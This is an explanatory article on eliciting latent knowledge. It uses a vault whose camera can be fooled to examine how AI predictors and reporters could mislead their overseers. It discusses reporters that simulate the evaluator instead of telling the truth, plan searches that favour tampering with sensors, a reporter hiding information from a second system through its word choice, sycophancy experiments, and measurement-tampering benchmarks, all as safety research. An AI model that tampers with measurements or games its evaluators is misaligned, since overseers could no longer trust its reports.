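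In a separate test, they gave each possible board a random label, trained the models on a few labelled games and checked how they labelled new ones. All five types of network treated two different boards as more alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. In Othello this shortcut has a price, since two boards with the same legal moves now may have different ones later. A model that merges states even there has still less reason to separate them behind a picture that never falls. (Both tests depend on what further training brings out, so the original latents may contain more of the board than the results suggest.)

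### The fooled camera and the missing diamond

ELK, by contrast, rests on the intuition that the predictor must represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues argue that if a Bayes net predicts the camera will show a diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, the tampering must affect the probabilities of the net's internal variables.

This argument is persuasive when the false picture is in front of the lens. In the plan in question, a robber takes the diamond. If the predictor accounted only for the theft, it would forecast an empty pedestal. Something else in its computation has to make the diamond appear in the forecast and prevent any guard who comes in later from appearing there.

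Both arguments can be right, because they concern different facts. The tampering affects the forecast for as long as anything happens in the room, but the diamond's current location stops affecting it once the false picture is up. A predictor could therefore represent the tampering without representing where the diamond is.

According to Christiano and colleagues, one sign that a model knows a fact is that its outputs would have had a much higher loss if the fact had been otherwise. This test gives the same division. The tampering passes, because a forecast of a diamond on the pedestal would have been badly wrong if the lens had been clear. If the diamond had still been there behind the picture, every frame would have been the same, so its location fails.

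The argument about tampering also has limits. A network might learn that the video stops responding to the room after a certain sequence of actuator movements, without representing a picture or a thief. A reporter would then have to recognise that regularity as tampering. If a fake stone is put on the pedestal, the network may retain even less information about the tampering. The predictor has to account for the swap when it happens, to avoid forecasting an empty pedestal, but if the fake is perfect it can discard information about the swap immediately afterwards.

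### When it is enough to know that the camera is fooled

The SmartVault's owner is choosing between plans, and may only need to know whether each one would fool the camera. The search can discard every plan that the reporter flags as producing a false video, then pick the best of the rest. Some of the discarded plans would have kept the diamond safe despite the false video, but the owner loses little as long as there is a plan that doesn't fool the camera.

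The owner also doesn't need to understand the trick. Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to what they call narrow elicitation, where the goal is only to learn whether things look normal for the ordinary reason. In their example, someone secretly removes a chair at 7:05 and puts an identical one in its place. It would be wrong to explain that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it, even in versions of the story where it may be debatable whether it is the same chair, such as when a person replaces it one tiny piece at a time. Christiano and colleagues would accept a reporter that could only attribute the resemblance to chance, provided it did not give the ordinary explanation.

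This is not enough when every option involves a fooled camera. If a burglar is going to cover the lens whatever the SmartVault does, the test rejects all plans, and the owner has to compare them by where the diamond ends up. The test also doesn't help the owner recover the diamond after a theft.

### Natural abstractions

For a reporter to answer questions about the diamond, the predictor must contain something that corresponds to what people mean by "the diamond". *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) describes a problem associated with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, which is that two models can make exactly the same predictions with entirely different internal variables. A predictor might have variables only for pixels, or only for atoms, and none for the diamond.

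The way information spreads is a reason to expect some overlap. The temperature of the air on one side of a room helps to predict the air on the other side, while the individual positions of its molecules are almost no help. In this line of work, an **abstraction** is a small summary of one part of the world that keeps what is useful for predicting other parts. Wentworth's **natural abstraction hypothesis** is that a wide variety of minds and machines should converge on much the same summaries. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay that disputes the hypothesis, states it in similar terms.

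In support, Wentworth and Lorell point to babies, who learn new words from a handful of examples, and must therefore already have most of the work of picking out possible meanings behind them. They also note that separately trained neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations. These observations make convergence plausible in ordinary cases. To find out when it is guaranteed, they define a **natural latent** by two conditions. ("Latent" here means any unobserved variable in a model of the world, whether or not the model is a neural network.)

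Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two observable things, such as two batches of rolls of the same die. A latent $\Lambda$ satisfies **mediation** if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once $\Lambda$ is known:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

The bias of the die does this. Someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the second batch from the first. A latent satisfies **redundancy** if either observable is enough to determine it, at least approximately:

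$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \approx 0 \quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \approx 0$$

where $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty that remains. In a photograph of a red bicycle, any small patch of the frame reveals the colour. A natural latent satisfies both conditions, as the temperature of a gas does for two well-separated portions of it, and as the die's bias approximately does if the batches are large.

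By the main theorem, a latent that mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$ determines every latent that is redundant over them. Information available from each observable separately is information they share, and everything they share must go through the mediator. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias, flipped 1,000 times and then 1,000 times again. The two batches nearly always have the same majority face. In an earlier draft, they calculate that one batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The bias mediates between the batches, so it must nearly determine the majority face, and it does unless the coin is almost fair.

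People can use the theorem to learn something about a network they don't understand. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice explains a series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts them equally well with a large neural network. If the first hundred numbers are independent of the next hundred once some set of activations in Bob's network is known, those activations must encode the bias, whatever else they contain.

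However, "encode" here means only that the information is present in the mediator. Extracting it may take far more computation than a small probe can do. The first batch of rolls is itself a mediator, because anyone who already has it learns nothing more about it from the second. Wentworth and Lorell use this fact to prove that their guarantee holds only for natural latents. It also means that a model that merely stores its old frames satisfies the theorem.

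### Applying the conditions to the vault

While the camera feed is accurate, the diamond's cut and colour appear in many frames, and any one of those frames is enough to tell that there is a diamond in the room. The diamond's state is therefore approximately redundant over the frames. It doesn't mediate between them by itself, since they also share the wall and the lighting, but the theorem only requires it to be redundant. Any latent that fully accounts for what the frames have in common must therefore contain the diamond's state.

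Once a picture covers the lens, no later frame shows the real diamond's state. In the earlier example, the diamond had a 0.2 chance of still being in place behind the picture. Another frame of the picture doesn't change that probability, so among histories like this one, 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the diamond remain after each new frame. Redundancy therefore fails, and a predictor's latents are no longer guaranteed to contain information about whether the diamond is still there.

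The draft by Wentworth and Lorell also gives a weaker redundancy condition, under which removing any single observable must lose no information about the latent. This suits video better in some ways, because a single blank frame no longer violates the condition. But it still doesn't guarantee that the predictor keeps information about the diamond. If the frames carry no information about a fact, removing one frame loses none, so the fact meets the condition automatically. The theorem then guarantees only that the predictor retains whatever information the frames contain about that fact, which in this case is none.

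If the false picture is a good likeness, the frames before and after the tampering may still share the diamond's appearance. A predictor that links the two stretches of video would have to encode that appearance. A reporter reading this latent could describe the diamond accurately, but the description would not prove that the diamond was present.

### A small flaw in the stone

A poor likeness can be detected by comparing it with earlier frames. Suppose the real diamond has a tiny nick on one facet, visible in the early frames. As long as the camera shows the real scene, the nick should be visible again whenever the angle and light are the same. If the thief puts up a picture of a generic diamond, the nick disappears from the video.

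The predictor's forecasts can reveal this break before anything happens. Say that one diamond in ten has such a nick. Under an honest plan, a nick in the early frames should raise the forecast chance of a nick in the later frames from 10% to nearly 100%. Under a plan that puts up a picture of a flawless stone, that chance is near zero whether or not the early frames show a nick. So a tester could keep the plan fixed, add or remove the nick in the early frames, and check whether the forecast changes. If it doesn't, the early and later frames don't show the same diamond. In terms of natural latents, the stone on the pedestal and the stone in the picture are separate latents, each with its own set of frames.

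This test doesn't need labels for where the diamond is, and it can use details too small for a person to notice. But even without tampering, dust or a change of focus can hide a nick. The predictor must also forecast such small details well, and the tester has to know which details belong to the diamond. A summary of everything the frames share combines the diamond, the wall and the lighting, and separating them is an unsolved part of the theory. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* also predicts that everyday concepts are more complicated structures, built from several natural latents.

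The test fails if the copy is perfect. A careful thief would photograph this diamond, nick included, or replay the camera's own recording. The nick in the early frames would then predict the nick in the later ones, just as it would in an untampered vault. The tester could try another change, such as turning on a lamp, because a photograph won't sparkle in response. But a display that simulates the sparkle would pass that test too. If the display reproduces every response that the camera could record, both vaults produce the same frames under all of these tests, and no calculation from the frames alone can tell them apart.

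A method that examines the predictor's computation instead could in principle go further. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes explaining why a model forecasts a stable diamond on footage known to be accurate, then checking whether the same explanation covers its forecast for a new plan. For a model that simulates physics, the explanation might be that the camera picks up light from an arrangement of atoms that doesn't change. This explanation fails if a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, even if the fake has every atom in the same position. The arrangement is normally stable because small disturbances don't move the atoms, but here someone engineered an enormous disturbance to end in the same arrangement.

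That would deal with the perfect copy, provided the predictor computes the swap. If it goes directly from the plan to "stone on the pedestal", its computation might look the same whether or not the diamond is swapped. Or it could usually forecast a stable diamond by applying a rule that things in the frame tend to stay as they are, which covers the fake too. When the Alignment Research Center described the method, it also had no adequate formal definition of an explanation, and it thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for large models would prove impossible.

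### Running the dynamics forward

If the predictor never worked out where the diamond went, perhaps someone could finish the calculation for it. Wentworth has suggested this as a way around laziness. The diamond's position and orientation in two successive frames make it possible to estimate them in the next. This relationship recurs throughout the truthful part of the video, so it is itself a natural abstraction and the predictor has probably learned it. One would extract the rule from the predictor, take the state of the room from the last truthful frame, and apply the rule step by step through the rest of the plan, ignoring the false frames:

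$$\hat{w}_{t+1} = g(\hat{w}_t, a_t)$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the estimated state of the room and $g$ is the learned rule. After enough steps, $\hat{w}$ should indicate whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

This assumes that the predictor contains such a rule in a form that works without new observations. The extra network of Teoh and colleagues comes fairly close, since it can update a latent many times without running the main model. But each update takes in the next piece of input, which the picture makes false. In the occlusion tests, many video models also stopped updating objects once they were out of view, so those models may contain no suitable rule to extract.

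Accurate forecasts don't show that a predictor has a model of the world. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. The formulas were nonsensical and differed from one sample of solar systems to the next. A comparison model that received the planets' true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time. The transformer's failure matters less for finding a hidden planet, because that requires the planet's position and not the force on it, and the transformer could generate long orbits accurately. But the failure is a warning about cases unlike the training data, such as a burglary with a covered camera.

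The starting state also has to contain everything that matters. If an accomplice was waiting outside the frame, no rule of motion applied to the visible room would predict that person's entrance. Much of the rule would have to describe what thieves do, since the stone goes wherever they carry it. Errors also accumulate, because there is no later frame to correct them. If each step keeps the estimate right with probability 0.99, the estimate is still right after a hundred steps with probability 0.37.

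A simpler way to make the predictor do the calculation is to request a forecast that depends on it. In the earlier example with predictive representations, the forecast for clearing the lens and then looking equalled the probability that the diamond was there. The owner could therefore add these two actions to the end of the plan and ask for the video. A lazy predictor would have to work out what is behind the picture, because that determines the last frames. To detect a fake on the pedestal, the owner could add a test of the stone instead. This works only if the predictor can forecast such unusual plans and some action would expose the truth. If the plan jams the picture in place or destroys the only means of testing the stone, adding these actions doesn't help.

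Even if one of these methods gives the right answer, it is doubtful that the predictor knew that answer all along. By the signs that Christiano and colleagues list, it did not, because no feature of its original computation lowered the loss by tracking the diamond. But people also use "know" more loosely. Someone who can multiply knows how to find 37 × 43 without having 1,591 in mind, and most people would accept that the answer was within that person's knowledge.

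It seems reasonable to draw the line by how much the derivation adds. If a few steps of the predictor's own rule lead from its latents to the missing diamond, the answer belongs to the predictor in much the same way as the product belongs to the person. If researchers have to supply a theory of burglars, or use far more computation than the forecast took, they have built a better model, and the answer belongs to that model. The formal goal of ELK sets a similar limit, because it doesn't allow a solution to need much more computation than the original model. A reporter could therefore satisfy ELK without telling the owner where the diamond is. If the diamond's location can't be derived from the predictor within that limit, an honest reporter should answer that the camera will be fooled and that it can't say where the diamond is.

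## Why right answers in honest cases do not settle answers in tampered ones

Some predictors may represent the diamond even when a false picture hides it from the camera, for instance because the picture is likely to fall down before the forecast ends. The owner would still need a probe or a reporter to learn from the predictor whether the diamond is there. Developers can train one only on scenes for which they have correct labels, such as films of a ball behind a screen, and then have to trust it on scenes where someone has tampered with the camera.

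### Two facts with the same labels

Suppose one latent records whether the diamond is there, as $d = +1$ or $-1$. Another records whether the camera will show a diamond, as $s = +1$ or $-1$, but twice as strongly. A simple probe computes

$$a\,d + b\,(2s)$$

and answers "there" if the result is positive. With an honest camera $s = d$, so the result is $(a + 2b)\,d$, and the probe gets every training scene right with any weights that make $a + 2b$ positive. It could rely on the diamond, on the camera or on a mixture of the two.

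Training often includes a penalty on large weights. Among all pairs with $a + 2b = 1$, this penalty favors $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.4$, which have the smallest sum of squares. If a picture then covers the lens and the diamond is gone, $d = -1$ and $s = +1$, so the probe computes $-0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6$ and wrongly outputs "there". If the predictor had recorded the diamond twice as strongly as the camera, the same training would have produced a probe that was also perfect on the honest scenes but gave $-0.6$ here, which is the right answer.

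Real latents are messier than this example, but it shows why a probe's accuracy on hidden balls does not guarantee accuracy when the camera has been tampered with. There is also some reason to expect latents to track the camera more strongly than the world, since training scores a predictor on frames.

A reporter that answers in ordinary language has the same problem. Christiano and colleagues point out that the direct translator and the human simulator have identical training loss, because they agree on every scene that people can judge. If the labellers make a mistake, the human simulator has lower loss because it reproduces the mistake.

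### Telling the labeller what is behind the screen

One remedy is to have someone who knows more than the viewer provide the labels. This is easy with occlusion, because whoever stages the film can take the ball out through a hatch behind the screen and label the scene "gone". For the SmartVault, Christiano and colleagues consider having a trusted person operate the actuators, try to fool people who are watching, and then label what really happened.

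How much this helps depends on the rival reporter. Besides the direct translator, training could produce a reporter that says what the camera will show, one that simulates an ordinary viewer, or one that simulates an expert who checks the footage and the actions for every trick known to people. Suppose the predictor has enough evidence to work out what happened in each of these scenes:

| Scene | Direct translator | What the camera will show | Ordinary viewer | Expert |
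|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball stays behind a screen that will lift | There | There | There | There |
| Ball leaves through a hidden hatch before the screen lifts | Gone | Gone | There | Gone |
| Thief takes the diamond and openly holds a picture up to the lens | Gone | There | Gone | Gone |
| Diamond disappears behind a false picture, by a trick unknown to people | Gone | There | There | There |

Correct labels for the hatch would penalise the simulated viewer, and correct labels for the obvious picture would penalise the reporter that follows the camera, but neither set of labels would penalise the simulated expert.

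Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a hundred software flaws that a person could find in the vault's camera. The operator exploits number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that the camera is fine. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the label wrong, but a reporter that simulates someone who checks all hundred flaws gets it right. This second reporter fails only when the SmartVault uses something that people don't know about, such as a quirk of transistors that corrupts the camera's memory.

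AI assistants could also teach the operator about transistors, but the competing reporter would then simulate the best-informed human those assistants could produce. Christiano and colleagues suspect that training a network on prediction may uncover some knowledge more efficiently than any process people could follow, in which case the predictor would still contain knowledge that its labellers lack.

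Better labels still help because each improvement reduces the number of tricks that a bad reporter would miss, which may be enough for a vault that faces only ordinary thieves. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe even one plausible case in which it fails, so their counterexamples show that a method could fail, not that it usually would.

### The impossibility theorem

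Friedl and colleagues formalized this worry as a theorem in 2026. They describe the situation with a **causal influence diagram**, a network of variables joined by arrows that represent causal influence. Each variable is a fact about the environment, a decision, or a reward used in training. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that whoever makes the decision knows that variable's value.

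In the paper's weather example, sunshine influences the temperature, rainfall and wind measurements. In the diagram, arrows run from these measurements and a question to the AI system's decision, which is its answer. The developers get the same measurements but no reading of the sunshine, so no arrow runs from the sunshine to the reward. For any decision, the paper calls the variables with arrows into it observable and the rest latent, meaning hidden facts about the world.

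Two parties with the same observables can differ in what they can infer from them. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that streams its camera and laser scanner data to a person. The person receives all the laser points but can't interpret them, while the drone's software may be able to work out an object's shape from them. The SmartVault's owner is in a similar position, with full access to footage and actions that only the predictor can interpret.

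The station's jammed wind gauge shows how two goals can diverge. Friedl and colleagues treat the jam as a distributional shift, a change in how some variable gets its value. In their formalism, an agent is a rule that assigns a way of answering to every shift, and it is robustly capable if its answers earn the highest expected reward under every shift.

The developers could mark the answers against the station's own report or against a second station. While the gauge works, both methods reward the same answers. After the gauge jams, an agent that aims to match the report answers "no wind", while one that aims to match the weather infers the wind from the other instruments. If the developers trained only with a working gauge, they can't tell from their records which agent they have.

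The theorem has four premises:

1. The reward follows the evaluator's best guess, so an answer earns 1 if it matches what the evaluator thinks most likely and 0 otherwise.
2. The evaluator is never wrong in the training situations.
3. The evaluator is wrong in at least one situation outside training.
4. The training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in the training situations.

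It follows that training may produce an evaluation simulator, the paper's counterpart of the human simulator, instead of an honest agent.

For the proof, let $D$ be the agent's answer, $E$ the evaluator's best guess, and $y^*$ the answer that is most probable given the agent's information. Compare two goals:

$$U = 1 \text{ if } D = y^* \qquad\qquad \tilde U = 1 \text{ if } D = E$$

and 0 otherwise. In training the evaluator is always right, so $E$ and $y^*$ coincide and the same answers are optimal for both goals. Now take an agent that is optimal for $\tilde U$ everywhere. It is also optimal for $U$ throughout training, so it counts as robustly capable, and by the fourth premise training may produce it. In the situation where the evaluator is wrong, this agent gives the evaluator's answer and scores 0 on $U$.

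Friedl and colleagues prove that if agents can predict the mistakes an evaluator makes in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator, because reproducing the mistakes gets more reward than honesty does. Unpredictable mistakes do less harm, since an agent can't learn to copy them and honesty may remain the best policy.

The theorem shows less than the paper's title suggests, which is that eliciting latent knowledge is impossible. Its conclusion follows from the fourth premise with little further argument. Friedl and colleagues also call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. So a method that reliably produced honest agents would still fall under the theorem until somebody had grounds to expect that result. The theorem also gives no probability for the bad outcome.

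The theorem leaves room for two kinds of strategy. Developers could look inside the model and reward what they find there, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as future work. Or they could use a training method that favours some agents, such as simpler ones, over others that do equally well in training. The theorem is too optimistic in assuming that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables. A real predictor may have nothing that neatly matches "the diamond".

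### How a search makes rare cases common

A reporter that fails only on rare tricks would be tolerable if the SmartVault chose its plans at random. But it searches for plans with good-looking forecasts, and tampering is one way to get them. How often the search ends in tampering depends on how hard it is to protect the diamond honestly, as these invented numbers show:

| | Clumsy burglar | Skilled burglar |
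|---|---|---|
| Plans that protect the diamond | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Plans that fake the video | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Share of good-looking plans that are fakes | 0.1% | 91% |

Tampering is equally rare among all plans in both columns. Someone who inspected 100,000 random plans would have a 90% chance of finding no tampering. Yet against the skilled burglar, a search that picked any plan with a good forecast would nearly always pick a fake. The reporter's accuracy on random plans or occluded scenes is therefore the wrong figure for judging its answers about plans selected by such a search.

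Adding the reporter to the search doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the SmartVault discards plans for which the reporter answers "gone", the remaining plans are honest defences and fakes that get past the reporter. When honest defences are scarce enough, even a few such fakes can outnumber them. Better sensors don't solve the problem by themselves either. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* warns that repeatedly improving the sensors could produce systems that work well for a long time and then fail abruptly.

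### Composite numbers that pass for primes

The Alignment Research Center compares the problem to a test for prime numbers. To apply the Fermat test to a number $n$, pick a random smaller number $a$ and check whether

$$a^n \equiv a \pmod n$$

which means that $a^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$. Primes always pass. Most composite numbers fail quickly, as 15 does with $a = 2$, because $2^{15}$ leaves a remainder of 8. But a few composites, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every $a$.

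The smallest composite number that passes the test for every whole number $a$ is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. If a prime $p$ doesn't divide $a$, then $a^{p-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by $p$. For 3, 11 and 17, the exponents $p - 1$ are 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. Therefore $a^{560}$ also leaves a remainder of 1 on division by any of the three primes that doesn't divide $a$, and $a^{561}$ leaves the same remainder as $a$. If the prime does divide $a$, both remainders are 0. So the number 561 passes because of a coincidence among its factors, rather than because it is prime.

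Below 10,000 there are 1,229 primes and only seven Carmichael numbers, so about 0.6% of the numbers that always pass the test are composite. A search between 10 and 10,000 for numbers that always pass and also end in 5 finds only 1105 and 2465. Both are composite, because no prime above 5 ends in 5. The extra requirement raises the error rate from 0.6% to 100%. In the analogy, the primes are honest defences, the Carmichael numbers are plans that tamper, and the extra requirement is whatever makes honest defences scarce.

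The analogy also casts doubt on the assumption that the predictor represents the diamond. The Fermat test gives the same verdict for 561, which is composite, as for a prime, and no number in the calculation distinguishes the two. If a predictor forecast smiling faces or safe diamonds in that way, it would contain no representation of the difference for a reporter to translate. If no efficient procedure could tell honest cases from tampered ones, neither rewarding honest answers nor studying the network would help.

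For primes, such a procedure does exist. The Miller–Rabin test also checks intermediate powers on the way to $a^{n-1}$. With $n = 561$ and $a = 2$, the remainder of $2^{280}$ is 1 but that of $2^{140}$ is 67, so 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. Modulo a prime, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and −1, so 561 must be composite. But people used the Fermat test for a long time before they had this improvement, and nobody has an automatic way to get from one to the other. A network might likewise learn the weaker procedure where its developers can't find the stronger one.

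For every example the Alignment Research Center had of two clearly different mechanisms, some known efficient method could tell them apart. This is only weak evidence that such a method always exists, because "different mechanisms" has no precise definition. The post gives about a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim is true and strong enough to rule out tampering. Its fallback is to make the sensors so robust that nobody could tamper with them by accident. Any plan that succeeded in tampering would then have to come from a process that aims at it, and that process might be easier to recognise than the plan it produces.

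### Rewarding different answers to the same video

Some proposals are meant to favour the direct translator without using labels for hard cases. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for such proposals and received 197. Its *ELK prize results* groups them by the counterexamples that defeat them.

One idea is that the developers could reward a reporter whose answers vary when the predictor's latents vary, even if the video stays the same. Suppose two worlds produce identical video, but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator must give the same answer in both worlds, while a direct translator gives different answers.

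A reporter can earn this reward by answering at random. Suppose a person who watched the video would think it 80% likely that the diamond was safe. A bad reporter can use the predictor's latents as a source of random numbers and answer "safe" in 80% of worlds and "stolen" in 20%, regardless of what happened. Its answers will differ in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, of randomly chosen pairs of worlds. If the diamond is really missing in 5% of these worlds, an honest reporter's answers differ in only 9.5% of pairs, so the random reporter gets the larger reward.

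Several entrants proposed rewarding useful variation instead by having a second AI system use the answers for some task. This is harder to cheat, but a reporter could still pass information to the second system through its choice of words or its answers to questions that people can't check.

Another prize-winning idea is to penalise answers that change abruptly between near-identical worlds. In one example, a robber takes one second to raise a screen with a false picture on it, then half a second, then a quarter, until by the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. What happens in the room hardly changes from the ninth attempt to the tenth, so a direct translator's answer shouldn't change, but a human simulator's switches from "stolen" to "safe". However, the developers have to measure how similar two worlds are by the predictor's latents, which may not vary smoothly with the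 world. If a predictor stored its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" would greatly change the facts described while barely changing the latents.

### Is honesty simpler?

People are often optimistic because direct translation seems simpler than human simulation. The predictor has already computed what happens in the vault, so the direct translator only has to find the answer and put it into words, while the human simulator needs a model of how people form beliefs about vaults. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which strong models trained on a weaker model's flawed labels corrected some of the flaws.

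Christiano and colleagues reply that the comparison depends on the predictor. A model of human beliefs stays the same size as the predictor grows, but the translation may grow with it. If the predictor represents rigid objects, finding the diamond is easy. If it represents molecules, atoms or fields, the translator has to find the diamond among them, and at some point simulating a person becomes easier than translating.

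The argument from simplicity is weaker still for a small probe trained to answer one question. The main alternative to a probe that tracks the diamond itself is one that detects a diamond in the coming frames. This alternative needs no model of human beliefs, only information that the predictor has to compute anyway.

Christiano and colleagues see more promise in penalising slow reporters, since a direct translator can reuse the predictor's work while a human simulator has to do its own inference. A related proposal penalises reporters for using results that the predictor computes late. The predictor should infer the theft before it computes the final video, so the direct translator could answer from earlier results.

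They also describe a robber who defeats this second proposal. The robber first tampers with the camera, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, the predictor hasn't yet computed whether the theft will happen, but it has computed that nobody will ever believe it did. A reporter trained to answer early can already output "safe" at that point.

How these effects balance in a large network is an empirical question, and small experiments may give overly optimistic results. The Alignment Research Center sees little reason for the human simulator to be easier to learn than the direct translator in toy worlds, and expects that simply training a classifier would work there. We would learn little from success in a toy world about a predictor whose model of the world is very different from ours.

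### Training with the strength of oversight as a label

Another approach is to tell the model how good the feedback is. Each training example includes a description of the evaluator, and after training the developers describe a better evaluator than any they had. Harris and colleagues call this evaluation-conditioned training and present it partly as a response to ELK. For the vault, the descriptions used in training might be of a casual viewer or a careful one, and the description used afterward might be of someone who walks in and tests the stone.

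The approach was tested on two small language models. In one experiment, a model was trained on political texts labelled as progressive or conservative, then asked for answers under the label "unbiased". An AI judge rated 64.8% of the pairs of answers even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% with shuffled labels. The original model, before this training, scored 82.0%, though it refused to answer more often. The labels therefore prevented about half of the drop in even-handedness.

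The other experiment was about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The model checked simple sums, and the reward for wrongly agreeing ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was. A label stated this suggestibility as a percentage, from 33% to 100%. Under a new label of 0%, the model approved 21.6% of the wrong sums, compared with 47.9% after training without labels. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs, six of which learned to follow the label.

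These results are encouraging, but the sums are an easier case than the vault. Correctly rejecting a wrong sum always earned a reward of 1, which was more than the reward for agreeing at every label below 67%. The honest answer was therefore already the best one in half of the training range, and the 0% label only required the model to continue a pattern it had learned. In the vault, the final label would have to make the model report tricks that no evaluator in training had caught.

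The Alignment Research Center had raised an objection to this kind of scheme in the prize results. If the developers train on increasingly careful evaluators without labelling them, the reporter may learn to simulate a somewhat more careful one. If they do label them, the simplest way for the reporter to do well is to learn what kind of process produces the answers for each label. Given a label that this process could never have produced, such a reporter may behave badly or treat the label as a mistake.

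Harris and colleagues discuss almost the same problem. They expect a description of a hypothetical evaluator to influence models to some extent, because it is still information about how someone will judge the answer, but they are unsure and say the matter deserves more attention. Their method may be best understood as a way to favour some agents over others that do equally well in training, which the impossibility theorem does not rule out.

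### Looking for abnormal reasons

The Alignment Research Center favoured **mechanistic anomaly detection**, which checks whether the usual explanation for the model's forecast of a diamond also covers a new plan. Developers flag any plan the explanation doesn't cover, so they don't need a reporter that understands diamonds.

Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through a simplified example. The game of life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and a glider is a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally across it. Scientists who can't see the grid have two sensors 25 cells apart. They notice that the second sensor fires exactly 100 steps after the first far more often than they would expect by chance. Gliders are the usual cause, but other patterns can produce the same readings.

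Suppose that gliders explain 99.99% of the correlation between the sensors, and that another pattern, an "acorn", explains the rest. The scientists consider every part of the full explanation that accounts for at least 99.9% of the correlation, including the part that leaves out acorns. If an acorn then sets off the sensors, this part fails to account for the readings, so the scientists flag the case. They don't need to know which part of the explanation describes gliders. In the vault, stable diamonds would take the place of gliders, and rare tampering in the training data would take the place of acorns.

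The method's main weakness is that it may also flag honest plans. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the training scenes, it stayed safe because nobody touched it. A clever defence against a real robber keeps it safe for a new reason, which may look as abnormal as tampering. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a 2025 essay by a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center, imagines a robber with a swarm of tiny robots and a SmartVault that shoots them down with its own swarm. The essay expresses doubt that any boundary would count this defence as normal and tampering as abnormal, and predicts false alarms even when a robber merely brings an unfamiliar drill.

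A second sensor, such as a pressure plate on the pedestal, might help. The Alignment Research Center suggests looking for the latest common cause of the two readings. Every honest defence, however novel, affects both readings by keeping the diamond safe, whereas a robber who tampers with both sensors has to deal with each separately. But a fake stone of the right weight would seem to defeat this method, because the stone would then be a common cause of both readings.

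The former researcher's essay also discusses a proposal to detect tampering by deleting half of a plan's actions and checking whether the cameras still agree. An honest defence may fail when cut in half, but the cameras will still agree about the result. Half of a tampering plan may leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty pedestal. This test would catch some crude tampering, but it is less likely to work if the SmartVault hires people to tamper, because half of that plan may just mean that nobody gets hired. It also raises a false alarm when the robber attacks the cameras and the SmartVault defends them, since half a defence leaves some cameras showing false pictures.

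Research on the approach has continued, mostly outside the Alignment Research Center. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found detectors that worked well on some tasks but none that worked on every model and task they tried. One obstacle, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), is that current methods for taking networks apart can show which latents are active but not which mechanisms are, because the mechanisms lie in the network's weights.

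*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tries to examine the weights using influence functions, which estimate how far a model's outputs on two inputs depend on the same parameters. The method treats a new input as suspect if its output appears to share little of this dependence with the outputs on a trusted set of normal examples. The trusted set still defines what is normal, so a novel but honest defence could presumably trigger this detector too.

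The Alignment Research Center has mostly put the idea on hold. The center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written in a personal capacity, reports that nobody has managed to turn it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for one. The group is instead working on using a network's weights to estimate how it will behave, without relying on samples of its behaviour. Some of its members remain optimistic that a good enough understanding of why a model usually does well would also reveal when it does well for the wrong reasons.

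## Tests that include tampering

The existing experiment closest to a fooled-camera test uses text and computer programs instead of video. In 2023, Fabien Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. It contains four datasets in which every measurement can look good even when the outcome is bad.

### Four datasets with false measurements

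Each dataset has a **trusted set**, in which every measurement matches the truth, and an **untrusted set**, in which some measurements may be false. A case whose measurements all look good is a **real positive** if the outcome is good and a **fake positive** if the outcome is bad. Developers who use the datasets know which set each case belongs to and what its measurements were, but not the true outcomes in the untrusted set. They have to build a detector that tells real positives from fake ones.

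| Dataset | Outcome of interest | Measurements | How a fake positive can arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program leaves a diamond in a list | Highest shine, highest hardness and printed contents of the list | The diamond is gone, but other code reproduces all three readings |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story reaches its profit target | What an auditor learns from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | The AI forges the website and the records |
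| Text properties | A text meets a condition that triggers three edits | Whether the edited text has three matching features | Other conditions trigger similar edits |
| Function correctness | Code does what its description asks | Results of test cases | Code that should add two numbers doubles the first one, and the tests only add a number to itself |

In the stories, GPT-4 supplied both the auditor's findings and the "true" outcome, so a fake positive there is a difference between GPT-4's answers to two questions. The vault programs don't have this weakness, because anyone can run them and check the list.

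### A robbery in a few lines of code

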